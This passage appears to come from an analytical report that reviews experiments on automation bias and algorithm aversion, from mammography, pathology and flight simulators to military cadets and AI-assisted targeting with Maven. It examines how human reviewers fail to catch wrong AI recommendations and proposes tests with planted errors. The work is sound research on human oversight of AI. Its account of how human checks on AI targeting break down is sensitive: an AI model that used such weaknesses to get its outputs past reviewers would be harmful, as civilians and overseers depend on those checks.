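The most dramatic figures come from an experiment on reading mammograms, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 per cent and 46 per cent. Experience clearly helped, but very experienced radiologists given a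 wrong suggestion still did much worse than inexperienced ones given a correct one. Because the researchers arranged the sequence to encourage trust, these figures are weak evidence of how often radiologists go wrong in a hospital.

### Whether shortage of time makes people defer

Goddard expected time pressure to increase automation bias and planned to test this with doctors, but too few took part and she had to drop that half of the experiment. In the pathology study, the experts did work under time pressure, with a ten-second countdown for half the images.

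Participants abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but this difference rests on very few cases and could be due to chance. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

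The AI cut the experts' average error by about 3 points under the countdown and by about 2 without it, so the hurried experts still benefited overall despite relying on it more. The study was too small to show that the benefit differs with time pressure, but the result fits the prediction by supporters of targeting software that it helps most when people have the least time. The hurried experts also made larger errors when the AI misled them.

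Findings from other studies conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study that found people depended more on automation under time pressure (Rice and colleagues, 2008) and another that found they depended less (Rieger and Manzey, 2022). In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people who were short of time found it harder to move away from an AI's prediction of how students would perform. In a study of consumers' price judgements, Zong and Guo (2022) found that time pressure made no difference to how strongly people stuck to the first figure they saw.

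Some of this disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In the pathology study alone, counting reversed decisions suggests that time pressure has no effect, while measuring how far the estimates moved suggests that it does. Tasks also differ in what people skip when they are short of time. An analyst with 30 seconds to review a long file of intercepted calls cannot form his own view, so he will probably rely on the software's score. If he has a clear video of an ambulance, he can identify it at once and will skip reading the software's reasons. The same time limit could therefore increase reliance on the software in the first case and reduce it in the second.

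Studies of workload, often treated as another form of time pressure, have also had mixed results. Lyell and Coiera's review linked automation bias to mental load. But in the prescribing experiment, neither longer cases nor interruptions made the students more likely to follow wrong alerts. This may be because they were already missing nearly four in five of the dangerous mistakes, which left little room for them to do worse.

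A countdown also imitates only one kind of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in hospitals usually comes from the number of cases, and that their experts may have behaved differently from people with a queue. Someone with a queue can spend ten minutes on a doubtful case by rushing the next five cases, but a countdown prevents this. In target review, the countdown resembles the deadline set by a missile launcher that is about to fire, while a long list of nominations resembles the queue. The experiment could not show whether reviewers with such a list spend their time on the cases that need it.

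### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

People can do better with a machine than without it and still add nothing to what the machine does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, tended to show gains. Combining the two usually improved results when people were better than the AI, but usually made them worse than the AI's own when the AI was better.

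This pattern makes sense if people who are good at a task are also good at noticing a machine's mistakes. It appears even in the 1999 flight experiment. Copying the aid every time would have produced 88 correct responses out of 100, and the students who used it got 89. They corrected nearly half of the aid's mistakes, but made almost as many of their own where it was correct.

Doctors have had similar trouble with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without one. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who used it missed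 most of that potential gain, either because they asked it poor questions or because they didn't believe its replies. This result looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias.

Newer trials are somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested software that makes suggestions while the doctor is still talking to the patient. It notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance, and that the benefits may be larger when doctors have training in AI or a workflow designed for collaboration. It also reports a sign of over-reliance. Task difficulty also matters. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a reliable aid made people more accurate on a hard task but made no difference on an easy one. An unreliable aid was no better than having no aid on either task.

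The gap in accuracy between AI and physicians has widened. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in the journal *Science* that compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

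Suppose one of those physicians reviewed the AI's diagnoses of 100 very hard cases, and the two made mistakes independently. The AI would be wrong in 17, and the physician would know the right answer in about 6 of them. The AI would be right in the other 83, but the physician alone would have misdiagnosed about 53 of those. A physician who wrongly overruled the AI in just one in ten of those 53 would lose about 5 correct diagnoses, and would need to correct 5 of the 6 errors to break even. On the emergency cases, the same physician could correct as many as 9 errors and would lose about 4 correct diagnoses, so review is more likely to help.

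The calculation assumes that the reviewer repeats the machine's work with less skill. A reviewer can add much more by using information the machine lacks. A doctor can notice that a scan belongs to a different patient without being better than the machine at diagnosis. A target reviewer who finds out that a photograph is four years old, or calls someone who knows the street, may catch an error that rereading the file would not reveal. If the software assesses the evidence in the file better than the reviewer does, the reviewer's time is better spent looking for information outside the file.

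### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most obvious remedy is to make people check the advice, but telling them to check does not reliably make them do it, as the medical students in Australia showed. Checking does help. In an experiment on software that screens job applicants, *Check the box!* found that people who checked made better decisions. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, also concludes that more effort spent on verification reduces complacency.

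Skitka tested several versions of this instruction with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the flight simulator. The aid again displayed six wrong instructions. With ordinary training, students obeyed an average of 3.8 of the six. Students told that they *must* verify every instruction obeyed 3.3, which was not reliably different. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. The result for pairs is a reason to doubt that a second reviewer would prevent such errors, although the second student also had arithmetic problems to do.

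Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help. Students with that training obeyed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of six, about a third fewer than those with ordinary training, but the training did not reduce omission errors. Experience with the machine seems to help less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice did not overcome it. The doctors in Pakistan still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training, though they might have followed more without it.

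Evidence is mixed on whether reminding people that they are responsible helps. Goddard concluded that greater accountability improved how people used advice. But BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which stressing the user's responsibility for the final decision didn't help, while showing separate ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did. A reviewer who sees "vehicle type: 9, location: 8, recent activity: 2" can start by checking the recent activity, whereas an overall 7 would hide that low rating.

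Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who first recorded their own findings were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore seems to make people more resistant to the AI's advice but no better at telling when it is wrong. This would help where the software is often wrong and do harm where it is usually right. It also doesn't protect people completely, since the 6 to 11 per cent of cases in Goddard's review were ones where people had already answered correctly. A first judgement also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the software could influence it.

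Studies conflict on whether displaying the machine's confidence helps people calibrate their trust in it. Goddard cites a 2006 study in which people used advice better when the system updated its stated confidence with each recommendation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that confidence information did not improve accuracy, speed or workload when people managed uncrewed vehicles. It suggests that people may depend more on a confidence figure when they are doing other tasks at the same time and feel they cannot verify the advice. If so, the figure may matter most to busy staff, who are also the least able to tell whether it is accurate.

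Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) got a better result with confidence ratings from a different source. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between about 1 and 14 points.

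This is one of the most promising remedies, because a second source can contain information that the first one lacks. But it probably looked more effective than it is because the errors were planted. Three independent models are unlikely to share an error that a researcher typed in. Different models' errors are correlated, though, so all three may well share one that ChatGPT made itself, and the light would then be green despite the error.

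*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of AI recommendations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had seen a misleading answer did no better after they also saw the model's reasoning. In the uncrewed vehicle task, however, greater transparency about the automation made people more accurate, possibly because they could verify the advice more quickly. Explanations are probably useful to the extent that they point to something the reader can check, and that may be true for soldiers too.

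In studies that Goddard reviewed, people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was displayed prominently, and imperfect systems did less damage when they reported a condition than when they issued a command. On a targeting screen, this would favour "radar signal detected here at 14.10" over "hostile: strike". The first wording is no less accurate and leaves the reviewer to draw the conclusion.

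### What carries over to targeting

These experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The effect appears in students, pilots, pathologists and radiologists, with both simple alarms and language models, so it would be surprising if targeting staff were not affected. Judging tissue images against a threshold, as the pathologists did, is also fairly similar to classifying objects in drone video.

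The size of the effect carries over to target review much less well. To see enough mistakes in a short session, researchers make the machine wrong far more often than a command would presumably tolerate. In both trials with planted errors, it was wrong in half the cases. A target reviewer might see only one bad nomination in a hundred and be less alert as a result. Knowing that people will die might instead make the reviewer more careful than any volunteer.

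The experiments also depend on a known right answer. Skitka's students had gauges that were always correct, so following the aid when it contradicted them was plainly a mistake. When the software contradicts a human source, a target reviewer often cannot tell which is wrong. Advice to trust one's own eyes is also much less useful when the imagery is blurred.

Pathologists can compare an estimate with a careful cell count, and doctors often learn from later tests whether a diagnosis was right. Targeting staff, however, may never find out who was in a targeted building. This probably makes them defer more to the system. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid failed more often followed fewer of its wrong instructions, and reviewers who never hear about failures have no reason to become that wary. A command could supply some of this feedback by adding nominations known to be wrong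 to a training copy of the system, then telling reviewers which ones they approved.

None of these experiments included an opponent. A tumour does not change its appearance in response to the software, and the researchers spread their planted errors across cases without trying to exploit a weakness. An enemy can learn which decoys the software labels confidently and use them repeatedly. Reviewers who had come to trust the software after months of good performance would then be relying on a record that no longer applied. Planted errors would test this better if the people choosing them were trying to get them past the reviewers.

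## Experiments with soldiers and simulated targets

The pilots, students and doctors in those experiments did not have to decide whether to kill anyone, and had no training in recognising an enemy. Several research teams have run similar experiments with officer cadets and serving soldiers, or have asked volunteers to make simulated life-or-death decisions. Their results conflict sharply, partly because the researchers measured different things.

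### How often people follow wrong advice about a target

In the largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. *What is Human in Judgment?*, which repeated the experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes the task. Participants learned to recognise an aircraft from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures, with feedback, and then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten more, in which parts of the aircraft were obscured. After most answers, an adviser gave its own identification, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and randomly varied whether its identification was correct.

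Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance on the AI peaked among people with low to middling knowledge of AI, then levelled off as knowledge increased. Those with the least exposure to AI were slightly wary of it. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. Few participants were close to expert, though. Only 25 of the 9,000 got the AI knowledge questions right, although the researchers' index also counted people's experience of AI and how much they had heard about it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them more credulous. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge, so they can't show what a course would do.

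In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covered only the easier pictures, which showed enough for participants to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent.

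Both figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for differences between the groups. These rates are still understated, because they include some trials in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed. In the practice round, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent. If they did about as well in the main task, cadets switched to the wrong answer roughly 11 per cent of the time, and civilians roughly 35 per cent, when the AI contradicted a right answer.

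The practice scores also raise a doubt about the comparison. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and trust in it, but the model could not adjust for every difference between the groups. The cadets were at an American academy and earned a little course credit for taking part, while the civilians came from nine countries.

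The civilians also took the survey in 2022, whereas the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes much more familiar. Kahn and her co-authors reply that recognising an aircraft was no easier in 2025 than in 2022, and that most people still know little about AI. The first point is true, but people could have become warier of AI without learning much about how it works.

The cadets made 20 mistakes. At the civilians' error rate they would have made about 46, and a gap that size is unlikely to be chance. The paper suggests that military education explains the difference, but says the experiment can't prove this.

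Participants deferred far more in a simulation of drone warfare. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reminded participants that their mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight images for about two-thirds of a second each. Each image had a symbol marking either enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

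In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their initial identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but when the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, not much better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot was a life-sized machine in the room or a projection on a screen. People who rated it as more intelligent followed it more often, which suggests that they believed it and were not just being polite.

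Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and participants did trust the robot more than its real accuracy justified. But they had no way to discover that accuracy. The robot told them it could process imagery and might be wrong, and nobody gave them feedback. They were also unsure of their own memories, rating their confidence at 55 out of 100 on average.

Participants accepted the robot's correction about 72 per cent of the time when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong, as estimated from the published figures. Under the break-even rule for advice, accepting corrections at these rates improves accuracy if the adviser is right in more than about 43 per cent of disagreements. This robot was right in only 28 per cent, because it was guessing while the participants were not. The same behaviour would have improved their accuracy if the robot had been moderately good.

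Dobos and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to protect a patrol with a simulated remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a gun, a camera or a phone, and had to positively identify hostile intent before shooting. Some clips had labels like those that recognition software draws around objects, and some of these labels were wrong. The cadets seemed to ignore the labels, since neither right nor wrong ones had a statistically significant effect on whether they made the correct decision.

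The cadets' apparent independence from the labels was not healthy, because their own judgement was often poor. In one series of clips, they did much worse when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, which means that they shot people who posed no threat. If the published estimates for the sharper footage come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that cadets were right about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle and only about 29 per cent when he had a camera. Correct labels could have improved these decisions considerably, but they had no detectable effect.

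In the other series, by the same reading of the estimates, the cadets were about 95 per cent correct in the sharper footage, whether the stranger held a gun or a phone. Correct labels therefore had little room to improve accuracy, although wrong ones could still have reduced it. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect in either series.

### Whether soldiers trust a machine less than a person

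Another kind of experiment keeps the intelligence the same and changes only who supplies it. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky did this in *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

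*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler's outline of the project, describes two plausible outcomes. Officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because AI has limitations and it is less clear who is responsible for its errors.

Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, and the gap was especially large when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky describes the direction of these effects but not their size, and stresses that a single study has clear limits. Still, this study has the largest military sample, and its results do not support the prediction that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes.

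It says much less about whether they approve the right strikes. Suppose officers receive 100 nominations, of which 10 are wrong. When the nominations come from human analysts, the officers approve 90, including 9 of the wrong ones. When they come from software, the officers approve only 75. The extra caution could have any of these results:

| Which nominations the officers now also refuse (illustrative) | Strikes | Wrong strikes | Wrong share |
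|---|---|---|---|
| 15 right ones | 75 | 9 | 12% |
| 9 right and 6 wrong | 75 | 3 | 4% |

The officers are equally averse to the software in both rows. In the first row, their caution makes the average strike less accurate and prevents no mistaken attacks. In the second, it prevents two-thirds of the mistaken attacks. Researchers have to know which nominations were wrong to distinguish the two cases.

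Officers may approve fewer strikes recommended by software than by human analysts because they underrate the software, because they overrate their colleagues, or both. In the Kabul drone strike, people put too much faith in a theory that other people had formed. If officers look less closely at a target because a human analyst vouched for it, the best remedy could be to make them as suspicious of the analyst as they are of the software.

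In one of the two experiments, participants also saw more of the information behind each recommendation. According to the abstract, this kind of explanation reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, saying more detailed information eliminated the gap. But the gap may have closed because officers approved more of the software's strikes, which would have improved accuracy only if the additional strikes were mostly on the right targets. In civilian experiments, explanations have sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

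The officers' own characteristics may also matter. A reader who summarised the paper's tables in a comment on Schneier on Security reported that vengefulness towards the adversary, conservative politics and being male were each associated with higher approval. A command that worries only about the software could overlook these differences among its reviewers.

Unlike the Israeli personnel, who preferred human sources, the West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI and for the human analyst. The description of the adviser's testing had more effect on the cadets, who switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told that testing was still under way. Civilians of the same age responded almost identically to the two descriptions.

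Calibrated reliance depends on paying attention to testing. In this experiment, doing so did not help the cadets, because the advisers were right or wrong at random whichever description they had. A command has a similar problem if it is fighting in a city with software that the vendor tested in a desert.

*What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures probably exaggerate the aversion greatly, because the cadets' total must include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet saw five easier pictures, and the AI was the adviser in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets would produce about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The paper calculates the cadets' percentages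 from 516 trials, which is nearly all of them.

Because the advice was right at random, about 258 of those trials should have contained correct advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin count 229 rejections of correct advice, or nearly nine in ten. Cadets who were good at the task are very unlikely to have started with a wrong answer and then refused to correct it that often. Many probably had the right answer already, received advice that agreed with it, and kept it. The researchers count a participant as following advice only if he or she switched answers, so these cadets would appear to have rejected it. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. This problem doesn't undermine the finding that cadets were less easily misled, but it makes the 44 per cent figure very weak evidence that soldiers reject good advice.

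All these participants met their adviser for the first time in the experiment, whereas targeting staff may use the same system for months. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The robot and the human adviser did the same jobs, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians would lead to about 4 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the soldiers would lead to about 6 million.

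After the cadets gave a first answer, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. About half of the 30 returned to their first answer.

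Tossell and colleagues did not measure the robot's influence at the start, so their results don't show whether months of teamwork removed any aversion the cadets had to machines. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, and some people change their minds simply because they are asked again.

The result is relevant to proportionality, which also depends on how people weigh civilian lives. About half of the cadets shifted towards accepting more civilian deaths after reading a short recommendation, and nearly all of those shifted again when the recommendation changed. The second shift is somewhat reassuring, but a real targeting screen may never show the opposing recommendation.

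Paul Lushenko asks American military personnel what they think of AI instead of observing them use it. He and Robert Sparrow (2024) surveyed cadets about future war. In *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), he used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions whose features vary at random, so that researchers can see which features affect their judgements. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views on its proper use and oversight.

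The West Point cadets also had mixed opinions of AI. They were more likely than the civilians both to find it exciting and to worry about its dangers, and on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people. Such opinions predict behaviour poorly, since Skitka's students underrated their computer aid and still deferred to it.

### Why the results conflict

One likely reason is that the experiments gave participants very different means of checking the advice.

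| Experiment | What participants could check the advice against | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Dobos and colleagues | The person on the video | Labels had no detectable effect |
| *What is Human in Judgment?*, easier pictures | A picture and a recognition guide | Cadets seldom switched to a wrong answer |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Their memory of a symbol they had seen briefly | Reversed their answer in most disagreements |
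| Tossell and colleagues | Their own values | About half changed their answer |

People followed the advice more often when they could see less for themselves. These were different people doing different tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive. Holbrook and colleagues found something similar within a single experiment. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed theirs.

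In the West Point experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin left the harder pictures out of their measure of automation bias because one of the identifying features was completely hidden and participants could not verify the advice. That was right for measuring automation bias, but it limits how far the result applies to targeting, because a file of intercepted calls is much more like the harder pictures than the easier ones. A reviewer with such a file would probably follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

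Shereshevsky offers another explanation, that people become reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The Israeli data fit this, since the gap between sources was wider when more civilians were at risk. But Holbrook's participants also believed they were deciding whether to kill, at least in the simulation, and most still deferred to the robot. High stakes alone can't be enough to make people resist a machine's advice.

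Whether the advice favours or opposes a strike may explain more. Refusing a proposed strike is a form of inaction, and psychologists have found that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action. Some of the apparent distrust of the software in Israel could be a general reluctance to act on doubtful grounds. Holbrook's participants also showed this reluctance, since they were less likely to reverse an answer if they had first identified the targets as civilians. Advice against a strike therefore changed their answers more often than advice in favour of one.

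If soldiers share that habit, it protects civilians to some extent. The Australian experiment is less reassuring. A correct label on someone carrying a camera amounted to a warning not to shoot, but the cadets showed no detectable sign of heeding it. A force that wants its software to prevent mistaken strikes needs its soldiers to accept such warnings, even if it doesn't mind them resisting proposals to attack.

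Dobos and colleagues suggest that their cadets ignored the labels because the instructions said they might be inaccurate. This may have contributed, but people followed Holbrook's robot despite its warning that it could be wrong. A general warning about errors seems to have little influence compared with the quality of the evidence in front of a person. Unfamiliarity could be another reason. The Australian cadets had relied on their eyes all their lives and had only just started using the labels. Months of accurate labels might have changed how much attention they paid to them.

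The participants faced no consequences for their decisions either. The West Point cadets earned 0.1 per cent of the available marks on their course just for completing the survey. They would not be named in a report if a rocket team escaped, as the analyst in the valley might be after refusing a nomination, and no commander was waiting for their list. Reports from Gaza describe approvals in as little as 20 seconds, and a second commenter on Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli personnel in the experiment behaved differently because researchers were studying them. The experiment and the reports are compatible, because soldiers can distrust a machine in an experiment and still approve its output quickly if their unit expects them to.

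Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin accept that an army's procedures can cause over-reliance on AI even when no individual is biased, and they suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could give two groups the same target nominations and tell only one that the commander expects 200 approvals by evening. If that group approved more incorrect nominations, the cause would be command pressure, whatever its members thought of AI.

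The participants are another limitation. Cadets are easy to recruit, and many will become officers, but the West Point group averaged about 23 years old and had not yet been commissioned. An intelligence sergeant with ten years' experience might catch mistakes that a cadet would miss, or might have learned to approve routine entries without much thought. The paper recommends repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and people later in their careers.

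### Missed alerts, long shifts and short deadlines

These experiments examine how people respond to advice from software, but none measures omission errors. At West Point, participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the researchers could not test for these errors. Some of the Australian clips had no labels at all, so a cadet had no reason to take the absence of labels as a sign of safety. To produce an omission error, an experiment needs software that normally marks every child in view and then misses one.

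This gap is serious because a reviewer who rejects the software's proposals may still assume that nothing is wrong when it flags nothing. The Israeli personnel were wary of strikes that the AI supported, but they might still have assumed that no civilians were present if a system that usually flagged civilians had flagged none. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so wariness about one kind of error may not carry over to the other.

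The experiments are also short. The West Point survey covered ten aircraft and took a median of 12 minutes. The Australian cadets watched about four minutes of video, and Holbrook's participants made 12 decisions. Tossell's cadets worked with their adviser for three months, but the researchers measured its influence using one dilemma at the end. None of this resembles a shift in which a tired reviewer approves hundreds of nominations and the last 90 have all been correct.

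The limited evidence on repeated use comes from civilians. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that people using large language models spent less and less time checking the results or exercising their own judgement. It also quoted a researcher, Dehghani, who thinks the models' step-by-step reasoning can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. A wrong nomination in a generally accurate list is such an exception. If soldiers' attention declines in the same way, West Point's figure for cadets on their first ten aircraft would be too optimistic for the end of a shift.

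As in the civilian trials, the AI was wrong far more often than a command would presumably tolerate. On average, it gave each West Point cadet about two wrong recommendations in ten pictures, and its advice was wrong about half the time. Cadets who noticed this had good reason to stop relying on the advice.

These experiments also don't show whether soldiers defer more to software when they are short of time. The West Point researchers set the difficulty of each picture by varying the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible together, so their effects can't be separated. The Australian clips were all about the same length, and Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked before giving their first answer. The claim that deadlines make military reviewers defer to software therefore depends on civilian studies, which disagree with one another.

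A large headquarters could run a more realistic experiment during its regular exercises. Suppose reviewers handle 200 nominations in a shift, and researchers plant errors in 1 per cent of them, or two per shift. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch to within about 10 percentage points would take roughly 100 planted errors. That means about 50 shifts, or somewhat more because some people are consistently better at catching errors than others. Half of the errors could be wrong recommendations and half could be missing alerts, but measuring the share caught for each kind to the same precision would take about 100 shifts. Researchers could also vary when in the shift each error appears, to begin to see whether reviewers catch fewer in the tenth hour than in the first.

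## Records of speed, accuracy and civilian deaths

No armed force is known to have published an experiment like that, so both sides rely on figures from exercises and wars. Most of these figures measure speed or output, and few measure how often targets were correctly identified.

### How much work the software saves

The best-known figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study, reports that about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

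This is a huge saving of labour, but the 2003 cell was fighting a war, while Scarlet Dragon is an exercise that starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets, so a wrong identification kills nobody. Michael Kurilla, the general who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, which does not show how many targets were mistakes.

Later sources also overstate the claim. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but 2,000 to 20 is a ratio of staff, not time. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour has been overstated too. Probasco describes it as a hope, and counts dismissing a target as a decision. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Maven can already do this, citing Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the National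 Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). But in a speech reported by Breaking Defense (2025), Whitworth called it a "new vision" that Army leaders were trying to meet.

Whitworth said in that speech that, during an exercise, one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. CSIS quotes an unnamed NGA official who told Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold increase. If the two gains multiply, targeting is now fifty times faster.

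Cukor estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, a five-hour job would include 291 minutes of gathering and 9 of analysis. Making the job ten times faster would leave 30 minutes, so analysts could gather data for 10 minutes and analyse it for 20, more than twice as long as before. Making it fifty times faster would leave 6 minutes, which is less than the original analysis took, even if gathering took no time. Although these numbers are rough and software may do some of the analysis well, past a certain point any further increase in speed must reduce the time people spend thinking.

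### What the Iran totals count

According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. In September, officials were still citing the total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which Stanley called "using AI at scale" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

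These are counts of targets, which people often confuse with strikes or flights. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* refers to 13,000 airstrikes, while Martin Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* reports White House figures of over 13,000 targets and over 10,200 sorties. One aircraft can hit several targets in a sortie, and several aircraft can attack one target. Anyone calculating an error rate from these totals would need to know whether the errors were counted by target, strike or sortie.

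It is also unclear how much of the total to credit to AI. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that hitting 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI". US forces had Maven throughout but averaged about 320 targets a day after the first day, so the software can't explain why the first day was three times as busy. Staff had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that by July the head of US Central Command was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

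In the opinion piece *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The Reuters report he links to can't be the source of that total, because it dates from 20 March, more than two weeks before the end of the 38 days the total covers. "Supported" is also vague, since it could mean that Maven nominated a building as a target or that someone used it to check how much fuel an aircraft had.

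Harper reports that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. This growth suggests that staff find it useful or that their commands have adopted it, but people can find a tool useful even when it is often wrong.

### How often the software is right

Public figures on accuracy are scarce and mostly old. In tests the press reported in 2024, human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. Manson's book gives lower figures for the first generation of models. Their accuracy fell below 30 per cent on new terrain in uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

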